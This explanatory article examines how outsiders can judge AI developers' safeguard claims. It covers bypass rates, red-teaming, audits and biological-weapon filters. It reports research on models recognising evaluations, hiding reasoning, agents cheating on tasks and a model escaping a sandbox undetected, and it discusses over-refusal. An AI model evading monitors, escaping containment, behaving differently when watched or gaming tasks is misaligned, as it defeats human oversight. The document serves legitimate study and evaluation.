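# Credibility and effectiveness of safeguards announced by generative AI developers

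## What developers announce and what each kind of claim asserts

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Well-known products include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Each is built on a model, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that training has adjusted to fit vast amounts of text and other data. A model that helps students learn chemistry can also give a poisoner some help, and an image generator that retouches photographs can also fabricate a nude picture of a classmate. Developers, the companies that build these products, therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a product from causing or assisting harm. They announce these safeguards in blog posts, policy documents and system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models.

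### The main safeguards and where they act

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data before they train a model. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes removing child sexual abuse material at this stage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that such filtering seems to work better against whole domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

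Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Usually, people rate the model's answers, and developers then train it to produce more answers like the ones rated well. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them, which works best against attacks that somebody has already thought of. Because refusal training works by changing the model's weights, it gives the model a strong tendency to refuse but doesn't guarantee that it will.

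A filter, also called a classifier, is a separate program that checks requests or answers while the product is in use and blocks the harmful ones. It can stop an answer that the model would otherwise have given. It uses extra computing power and sometimes blocks a legitimate request, an error known as over-refusal. In a safeguards plan for its more capable models, Anthropic describes filters that work in real time and slower, more powerful ones that search past conversations for signs of a bypass (often called a jailbreak), which is a harmful answer obtained despite the safeguards.

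Account monitoring covers a user's activity over time, while a filter checks a single exchange. According to Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, the company tracks which customers break its rules, takes automatic action at set thresholds, and has staff review edge cases. By then a user may already have received a harmful answer, so monitoring mostly limits repeat misuse.

Age estimation sorts users before most of the other measures apply. OpenAI's planned system predicts whether a user is under 18 and, when unsure, gives that person the more protected version; adults can then verify their age. With this default, the company accepts restricting some adults by mistake in order to give fewer children the adult version.

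With restricted access, a developer decides who may use a model at all. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, only to selected partners, and published a 244-page system card for it. Access rules can also loosen safeguards, as when Anthropic lets some users work with models whose answers its filters do not restrict.

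Labels are the last safeguard to take effect, after the output has left the product. A watermark is a faint pattern in pixels, sound or word choice, and metadata is a record of origin stored in the file. Both help people recognise a fake if nobody has removed the label, but they do not prevent anyone from making one.

Developers combine these measures because each one fails some of the time. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence-in-depth and compares it to layered slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another. If refusal training and a filter each miss one harmful request in ten, together they miss one in a hundred, but only if their misses are unrelated, and a skilled attacker looks for requests that get past both. The combined protection also fails when a developer publishes a model's weights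 for anyone to download. Filters, monitoring and age checks stay on the developer's servers, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

### Four kinds of claim

Announcements about these measures make four kinds of claim, often within the same page.

An existence claim asserts that a safeguard is in place. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had switched on new filters for its model Claude Opus 4, to stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The announcement said the filters were not aimed at unrelated harms, bypasses that work only now and then, or single facts that anyone can look up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' published rules for testing and protecting their most capable models. It found that one company's rules list "potential safeguards" without committing the company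 to any of them, so the list does not assert that any of those safeguards is in place.

A performance claim gives a figure for how well a safeguard works. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first Constitutional Classifiers filter cut the success rate of bypass attempts from 86% to 4.4%, and a later version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of live traffic.

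A harm claim is a claim that a safeguard has made the world safer. Anthropic makes a general one when it says the work of its safeguards team gives Claude protections that are "effective in the real world".

A promise concerns future conduct. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, dated 2 September 2025, OpenAI promised to introduce parental controls within a month and previewed its plans for the next 120 days. Frontier safety frameworks consist largely of conditional promises that a company will add stronger protection if a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies that had published such a framework by November 2025.

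Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the next. Proof that a filter is running does not show that it works, because it may catch almost nothing. A performance figure applies only to a particular set of attacks and number of tries. If each try had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the rate given above, a person who tried ten times would get through about 36% of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, since real attempts are not independent, but persistence does help attackers. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still get past current safeguards about half the time.

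Showing that a safeguard reduces harm takes more evidence than showing that it improves a model's performance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a model update cut responses falling short of the company's own standards by 65 to 80%. For conversations about severe mental illness, the page gives three measurements of the same update: a 65% drop in such responses in live traffic, a 39% drop when clinicians compared the new model with an older one, and a rise in compliance from 27% to 92% on an automated test. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately hard tests do not represent ordinary use. All three measurements cover the model's responses, not what happened to the people who received them. Estimating the effect on harm would require knowing how many users would have acted on a bad answer, how many got it from another product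 instead, and how much the chatbot added to what a search engine already offered. Developers seldom estimate this last quantity, the marginal risk, in a form that outsiders can use.

A developer that has kept its past promises may still break the next one. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, argued in comments to a Californian working group (CDT, 2025) that the temptation to drop a transparency commitment may grow as models improve, because a more capable model earns more and each week of delay costs more. It cited reporting that Google had already broken a 2023 commitment to publish reports on significant new models. Keeping a commitment also doesn't show that it made anyone safer. When Anthropic looked back at its own framework, it could say that the stronger standard had proved feasible, that it had activated the safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind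 had adopted somewhat similar rules within months, but these are all results about what companies did.

### Effectiveness and credibility

A safeguard's effectiveness is how much it reduces the harm it targets in real use. Its credibility is how much reason an outsider has to believe what the developer says about it.

A safeguard can work well even when there is little public evidence that it does, and developers sometimes have a good reason for not publishing more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers withhold details of the weapons scenarios they defend against because those details could help an attacker. The public then has to take the defence largely on trust.

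A sincere claim can also be wrong. Anthropic said its first weapons filter had "worked quite well", but further testing found two broad categories of attack to which it remained vulnerable. The original figures need not have been dishonest, since they described the attacks that testers had tried. The auditing paper treats this as a separate problem from bad incentives: developers have a limited ability to foresee how their own systems will fail, and a team that works closely together may stop looking for failures.

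A credible statement may describe a weak safeguard. For example, when a developer admits that users can remove a label from an image, outsiders have good reason to believe it.

### Why believing a developer is hard

Credibility matters partly because users cannot judge safeguards for themselves. Economists call a product a credence good when buyers cannot assess its quality even after using it. *Three Ceilings* (2026) applies the idea to expert services such as legal work, and the idea fits safeguards at least as well. A parent whose child has never received a dangerous answer cannot tell whether a filter blocked one or the model would not have given one anyway. The developer has the logs and test results and knows which tests it chose not to run, but it also gains customers and investment from being believed. Brundage and colleagues describe how a developer's safety staff can come under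 pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a product ships on time.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) examines what happens when nobody checks the claims AI agents make to one another about their abilities, but its reasoning applies more generally. If a claim costs nothing to make, unreliable providers copy the claims of reliable ones. Buyers can do no better than treat both alike, so money spent on reliability earns no return. Honesty becomes the better policy only when the total cost of sustaining an overclaim through checks and repeated dealings exceeds the one-off gain from making it. Brundage and colleagues expect the same problem among AI developers, where careful firms pay for safety work and careless ones make similar claims more cheaply.

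A developer can raise *c* by making statements that are hard to fake. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, catalogued these costly signals in a 2023 brief. A company can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, sink money into testing facilities, accept continuing costs such as regular verification, or make an upfront investment that it can recoup later, for instance in more interpretable models. A warranty or indemnity is a stronger signal because the seller pays when the product fails, so a seller who expects failures will hesitate to offer one. *Three Ceilings* argues that commitments of this sort are the signals that remain once AI has made polished documents easy for everyone to produce. They may be hard to obtain for generative AI, since some insurers now exclude AI-related harms altogether. Most costly signals also show only that a company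 means what it says, and it may still be mistaken about its filter.

The other way is to make statements easy to check. In theory, firms should do this voluntarily. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises a classic argument by the economists Grossman and Milgrom that where firms can prove their quality, buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality, so firms with anything good to show will show it. The argument holds only if buyers can verify the proof and find silence suspicious, and AI developers can often cite security as an excuse for silence. The paper adds that AI designers can instead win users with cues of trustworthiness, such as a confident tone, which cost far less than verifiable disclosure.

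### Verifiable claims, from 2020 to 2026

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report with 59 authors, several of them at OpenAI and Google. They observed that passengers trust the laws, norms and institutions around an aircraft maker rather than its publicity about safety. They asked AI developers to make verifiable claims, defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. The report's list of typical claims runs from the fairly concrete, such as a pledge to follow a stated data protocol, to "we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests", which no observation could refute. Brundage, Avin and colleagues concluded that many claims were too vague to assess with the information available.

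By that standard, "effective in the real world" is too vague to test. A developer would have to specify the harm, the users, the period and the comparison.

The report proposed ten mechanisms, including third-party audits, in which an outside body checks a developer's claims using non-public information, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the safeguards fail. The ten also include rewards for reporting flaws, shared records of incidents, and computing power for academics who want to test companies' claims. The report acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified and that governments would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

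Nearly six years later, the central mechanism was still missing. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which shares its lead author with the 2020 report, states that rigorous audits with deep access to non-public information do "not yet exist" for the leading developers, although a few early reviews come closer. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer, and system cards sometimes did not name them. Each assessment covered a product at one point in time, although companies update their products continually. Companies took part voluntarily, so an evaluator who wanted to be invited back depended on the company's goodwill.

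Researchers who test models without an invitation risk a ban or legal action. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven major developers and found that none gave outside testers comprehensive protection; leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of the relevant research. These restrictions lower *c* for any developer inclined to overclaim.

Government testing could fill part of the gap, but it adds to outsiders' confidence only to the extent that they can see it. In July 2026, TechCrunch's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* discussed the secrecy of the US process. An opinion column in Semafor pointed out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. The columnist's explanation was that officials did not yet have a mature testing method, not that they were hiding one.

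## How a safeguard claim can be checked

Outsiders can check a safeguard claim in several ways, which differ mainly in how much access they require. Anyone with an account can send a chatbot a list of dangerous requests. Running the same list with the filters switched off requires the developer's cooperation, and working out whether a safeguard has reduced harm requires records that even the developer may not have.

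### Scripted prompts

The easiest check is to send a product a fixed list of requests it should refuse and count the harmful answers. A second AI model often does the scoring. Because the list stays the same, testers can compare the counts across products, or for one product from month to month. This works well for catching a safeguard that is missing or has got worse.

Testing is better at showing that a safeguard fails than at showing that it works. Suppose a tester sends 300 requests and gets no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is still about 5% when *p* is 1%, so a tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. A 1% rate would mean about 10,000 failures in a million such requests. Under the statistical rule of three, the true rate may still be as high as roughly 3/*n* after *n* independent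 tests without a failure. Lowering that limit to one in a million would therefore take about three million clean tests. Because the rule assumes independent tests, it does not apply to 300 rewordings of a dozen requests.

The arithmetic applies only to conversations that resemble the requests on the list. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines three sets of questions that developers use to measure hazardous biological knowledge. The questions in one set, WMDP, often read more like a science quiz than anything a person would need to know in a laboratory. Two of the three sets were also largely saturated, meaning that models now score so close to the top that the sets barely distinguish between them. These sets measure what a model knows rather than what it refuses, but lists of forbidden requests also become less informative over time. Once a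 list is public, it can end up in training data, and a model may then do well on the list without doing well on requests outside it.

### Invented users and covert tests

Some safeguards depend on who the user is. A tester cannot examine a teen mode from an adult's account, so the tester invents a user, such as a 13-year-old with a date of birth, some interests and a few days of conversation. The test shows whether the promised protections switch on for such a user and, if they don't, what a child would see. The tester can publish the conversations, so non-specialists can judge the evidence.

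A test that uses accounts posing as children does not show how often real children meet the same failure. The tester chose the character and probably steered the conversation towards trouble, and a handful of accounts is a small sample. Age estimation makes the results harder to interpret. A system that predicts age from behaviour may correctly identify the tester as an adult, in which case its failure to protect the fictional child is weak evidence that it would fail a real one. The test can also overstate protection, because a fictional child who gives an honest date of birth is easier to protect than a real child who lies about it.

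Most tests of this kind are run without the developer's knowledge. This secrecy matters because a developer that knew which accounts belonged to testers could give them a stricter version of the product or have staff watch them more closely. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut emissions during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

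A covert tester uses the same product as customers but sees only the final answer. The tester therefore cannot tell whether a refusal came from refusal training or from a filter, or which of them failed when the answer is harmful. The tester also may not know which version of the model replied. If the developer says it cannot reproduce the result, outsiders have to weigh the tester's screenshots against logs that only the developer can read.

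### Red-teaming and bug bounties

Red-teamers try to get past a safeguard, changing their approach after each refusal as a determined misuser would. Developers hire some of them directly, and others work for bug bounties, standing offers to pay for reported flaws. A single success proves that a bypass exists, but a failure shows only that these testers did not find one with the skills and time they had. A failure therefore means little unless the testers also report how much effort they made.

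The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long it takes to bypass their safeguards. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal bypass, one that works across many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. That roughly 40-fold increase would deter a casual user. However, every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, and if someone shares a universal bypass, others can use it without having to find it themselves.

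An attacker's persistence matters as much as skill. If 5% of attempts get past a safeguard and each attempt is independent, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 64% of the time. In practice, a filter that has blocked a request once will probably block it again, which lowers the attacker's chances, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts.

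Prize money attracts people who would never work for a developer. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported a public competition offering $300,000 for ways to bypass the safeguards of leading companies' models. In early December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which turns contest attacks into standing tests and runs them on each new release. It opened with 17 sets of tests and 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

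The tracker's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models, and the published figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. On the chemical test, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Under the independence assumption, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 25% against the first model and 69% against the second. Those two numbers are only illustrations, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker's chemical and biological results worsen under sustained pressure. The tracker also tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI is processing. The figure for that test is the chance of at least one success in 15 attacks, so the same percentage is a much stronger result than it would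 be for a single attack. Scores ranged from 2.3% for the best model to 94.3% for the worst.

A tracker like this has two advantages over a developer's own report. The same tester treats every company alike, and the public can see any decline between versions. However, the test items are private, so outsiders cannot inspect them. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also releasing a dozen tests developed with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. The model that scored 94.3% was Nvidia's, so the partnership has not obviously led to favourable treatment.

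Different testers still report different scores for the same model. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a rate of 4.1% on a Gray Swan test that measures how often AI agents cheat on a task instead of doing it. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the same model scored 11% on CheatBench, a similar test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Both figures can be right because the tasks differ. Comparisons between models on the same test are more useful than the absolute rate on any one test.

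### What the law lets outsiders test

Uninvited testers run a legal risk, partly because a careful researcher can look exactly like an attacker to the developer. The company could sue for breach of contract or, in some circumstances, invoke laws against unauthorised access to computers. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours, which are legal or contractual protections for good-faith testing. These would cover only testers who follow established good practice, so that nobody could use them as a general excuse for causing harm.

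A developer's promise not to sue does not protect testers from criminal prosecution. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the hardest case, child sexual abuse material. In the United States, deliberately generating such images is a crime, even to test whether a safeguard prevents it. The ban applies to academics, developers and the hotlines that receive reports of abuse. Police are allowed to run such tests but may lack the money or expertise. Some developers say they test related, legal concepts instead, and others say they avoid testing altogether.

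Researchers can use harmless images as stand-ins for abuse material to study how a safeguard might fail. Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blond people and, separately, on pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then produce blond people in glasses, although no such pictures were in their training data. This suggests that removing abuse images from training data may not be enough if a model can combine innocent pictures of children with adult material. The experiment cannot establish a failure rate for any commercial product, and under present US law almost nobody could measure one directly. The paper recommends that governments let vetted institutions run tests under secure conditions.

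### Testing with the safeguards off and on

Before-and-after-safeguards testing measures what a model can do first without its protections and then with them. The developer has to supply a version that has no filters and refuses little or nothing. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish both sets of results because either one alone can give false reassurance. A model may look safe only because it knows too little to be dangerous, in which case its safeguards will not have been properly tested when a more capable successor arrives. If a model refuses nearly everything but nobody has published what it can do without safeguards, outsiders cannot tell how much harm a successful bypass could cause.

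They illustrated the point with four models that are now obsolete. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from chemistry questions harmless enough to get past the filters. Then they rewrote the questions as plainly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
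|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally worrying when judged by knowledge alone. Compliance alone makes o1 look much like the two weaker models, although a successful bypass of o1 would reveal more. Bowen and colleagues describe the exercise as a demonstration and their cut-off points as arbitrary. They also found that companies differed in what they published. OpenAI had published results for o1 both with safeguards on and with refusals reduced. Anthropic had published only results with refusals reduced, Google only results with safeguards on for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek no safety evaluation for its R1 model.

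Governments now run some tests of what models can do without their safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* describes one from December 2026, in which AISI had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company network that had no human defenders. Both models succeeded, and AISI called the result a lower bound on their abilities. The test shows the level of ability that safeguards need to contain, but it did not measure how well they do so.

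Tests with safeguards off can also underestimate the danger if the developer does a poor job of getting the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), an analysis by the writer of the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, gives examples. When other researchers redid some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set went from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind once scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated with several attempts allowed.

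Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the published evidence was not enough for a reader to reach the companies' conclusions. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but the company still placed it below its high-risk threshold without explaining what result would have put it above. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind shared scores on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant. Stein-Perlman did not conclude that the models were dangerous. He thought, for example, that Meta's reasoning was wrong but that its model did lack dangerous hacking abilities.

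*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares company reports with STREAM, a reporting standard with 23 criteria. At least one report met 16 of the criteria at least partly, so companies can evidently disclose most of this information. Individual evaluations met a smaller share. The o3 report fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19 for any evaluation. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from published model documentation and evaluation reports and judged 38.1% of all claims and 26.3% of safety claims to be well supported.

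Stein-Perlman's objection is somewhat weaker for the newest models, because companies now concede more about what their models can do. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both models reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A company that concedes this can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, so its case for release rests on its safeguards. This makes the second half of the before-and-after test the more important half.

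### Third-party audit

An auditor with non-public information can check things that prompting a model cannot reveal, such as whether a filter covers all of a company's products and whether managers overruled the safety staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Each higher level requires more access, which can include the model's internals and training process, the company's use of computing power, its governance records and interviews with its staff.

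| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information; heavy reliance on what the company provides | Conclusions mainly about one system | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information; less reliance on company statements | A broader judgement of risk across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
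| AAL-3 | Deeper access; fewer assumptions taken on trust | Conclusions about the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to check for deception by the company itself | Confidence that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Every audit possible today therefore leaves a company some room to mislead the auditor. That is tolerable if the audit report discloses it. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. To protect secrets, a company could show sensitive documents to a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

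The terms on which outsiders get access affect the value of their findings. Developers usually negotiate these terms privately, case by case, and can influence a test's timing and scope as well as what the tester publishes. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of existing evaluation reports, found that most leave out the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the type of access they had. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, discloses some of this information. It states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments but that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies' goodwill for access.

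Developers can weaken a test by setting conditions on how outside testers run it. AISI uses AI models to read the written reasoning that other models produce as they work. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning of OpenAI models. AISI said that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Models from one family may miss the same problems. In one simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read only a log of actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI has since moved towards more access in at least one respect. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) notes that the company will allow some form of embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working within the company.

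### Data on real harm

The methods so far measure how a product behaves. To learn whether people are safer, researchers need evidence from outside the product, such as reports to hotlines, police records and surveys of victims.

Kale and colleagues report that the main US reporting centre for child sexual exploitation received more than 440,000 reports of related AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023 and 2024 combined. They also cite a survey in which one in 17 American teenagers said they had been victims of deepfake nude images. These figures show that a problem exists and give some idea of its size, but they do not identify the product behind each image. The number of reports also depends on how hard companies look and what they choose to report. A company that installs a better detector will send in more reports, which will make its safeguards seem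 to be failing even though they have improved. Surveys do not depend on company detection or reporting, but victims rarely know which tool the perpetrator used.

Showing that a safeguard reduced harm also requires a comparison, perhaps between regions that received it at different times. Developers could arrange such comparisons more easily than anyone else because they control the timing of their releases. Researchers would still have to check whether the harm had moved to another product.

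As evidence, developers' own logs fall between a test and a measure of harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains the uses and limits of monitoring real use. Monitors miss some misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and a safeguard that blocks an action hides what the model would have done next. OpenAI also has several models continue the same stored conversations, with identifying details removed, and compares the results. This keeps the tests close to real use without waiting for a failure to reach a customer.

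### Why a careful test can still mislead

Companies change their products faster than outsiders can test them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than version 5.1. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the requests that are no longer blocked had been blocked by mistake, and the change benefits users. But a laxer filter would produce much the same drop, and test results for version 5.1 cannot show which happened. Developers can also tighten safeguards between a test and a release. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted how GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol refuse high-risk requests after noticing that the models resisted bypasses less well.

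The Fable figures also show why a tester should measure over-refusal. A chatbot that declined every request would get a perfect score on any list of forbidden ones. A fair test needs a second list of legitimate requests that look alarming, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. A report that gives only the first score leaves out how often the safeguard refuses ordinary users' legitimate requests.

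Test prompts tend to be tidier than real conversations, in which people misspell words, switch languages and wander from the subject for hours. OpenAI's three measurements of a single update, described earlier, gave quite different estimates of how much it had helped. The rule of three does not correct for differences between test prompts and real conversations, because it is valid only if the tested conversations are a fair sample of the real ones.

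A newer problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, AISI warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

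Testers have relied on that written reasoning to judge whether good behaviour is genuine, and AISI found it becoming less informative. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. In another experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected version, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Undetected escapes therefore made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught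 nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

The 96% figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs. Outsiders most need to know the size of the effect, and developers have published little about it. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but did not estimate how far the choices changed or in which direction. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has published an argument that such assessments are less reliable than company reports suggest, partly because the models probably recognise them.

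Exame reports that six models voiced suspicion of a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI analysed. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says that models which often reason about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect suspicious models to behave better in the test. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the models ranked similarly in both settings even where their rates differed.

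Most of this research concerns how AI agents behave on their own initiative, so it applies to some safeguards against misuse more than others. A filter classifies whatever text reaches it, which leaves little room for its behavior to change during a test. Refusal training works through the model itself, so a model may refuse a dangerous request more readily if it classifies the request as a test than if it classifies it as coming from a customer.

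## Filters against help with biological weapons

Developers have published more evidence about their filters against biological weapons than about any other safeguard. They fear that a chatbot could guide a person with little training through work that normally takes a specialist. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, point out that such a person needs detailed answers to nearly every question and usually cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A single leaked fact is therefore less worrying than a universal bypass, which would provide reliable help at every step.

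### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, matches levels of dangerous ability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models ran under ASL-2, which includes refusal training on weapons questions and defences against opportunistic theft of a model's weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 that month, Anthropic activated ASL-3, which it designed to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. ASL-3 added the filters, a wider search for bypasses and tighter security around the weights, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

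Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 only at preventing extended help with a complete weapons project, beyond what a person could manage without a language model. ASL-3 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but according to a footnote in Anthropic's announcement, the measures at first focused on biological weapons alone because the company believed these accounted for the vast majority of the risk. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was capable enough to need the protections. It switched them on early to gain practice and said it might remove or adjust them if they proved unnecessary.

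In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company argues that these safeguards meet its own standard. The published version leaves out proprietary details, preliminary analyses and anything that could help an attacker, so outsiders can follow the argument but cannot see all the evidence.

OpenAI reserves the rating "High" for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It first applied the rating in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product crossed the threshold but was activating the matching safeguards as a precaution. It gave the same explanation when it rated GPT-5's reasoning model High, and it later made GPT-5.5 Instant the first of its Instant models with that rating. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that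 works on nuclear and biological dangers, presented this caution as an example for other developers.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is a stronger statement than Anthropic had made before. Anthropic judged that the model could assist with known chemical and biological weapons but had not crossed the next threshold, which concerns novel ones. It called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. A filter failure could therefore do more damage now than in 2025.

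### How the layers fit together

Developers train the model to refuse dangerous questions and use filters that can stop an answer partway through. They also monitor accounts as a backup, and let vetted researchers bypass some of these safeguards.

To measure what refusal training and filters each contribute, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the prompts that red-teamers had written during an earlier test. A model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and refusal training lowered this to about 14%. Adding a filter on requests lowered it to 2%, and adding a second filter on answers lowered it to 0.5%. The red-teamers were practised at getting round refusals, so refusal training probably does more against ordinary users than these figures suggest.

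*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI first uses a fast filter to pick out conversations about biology, then a more compute-intensive one to examine only those.

Monitoring is useful because a single scientific question rarely reveals what the answer is for. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). In *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician Céline Gounder notes that there were five cases and that Anthropic acted voluntarily; had it done nothing, there would have been no legal protections. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes one scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify a virus, which can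 be legitimate work. Anthropic could not determine whether the researchers meant harm, but it closed their accounts because they had combined sensitive research with attempts to conceal it.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

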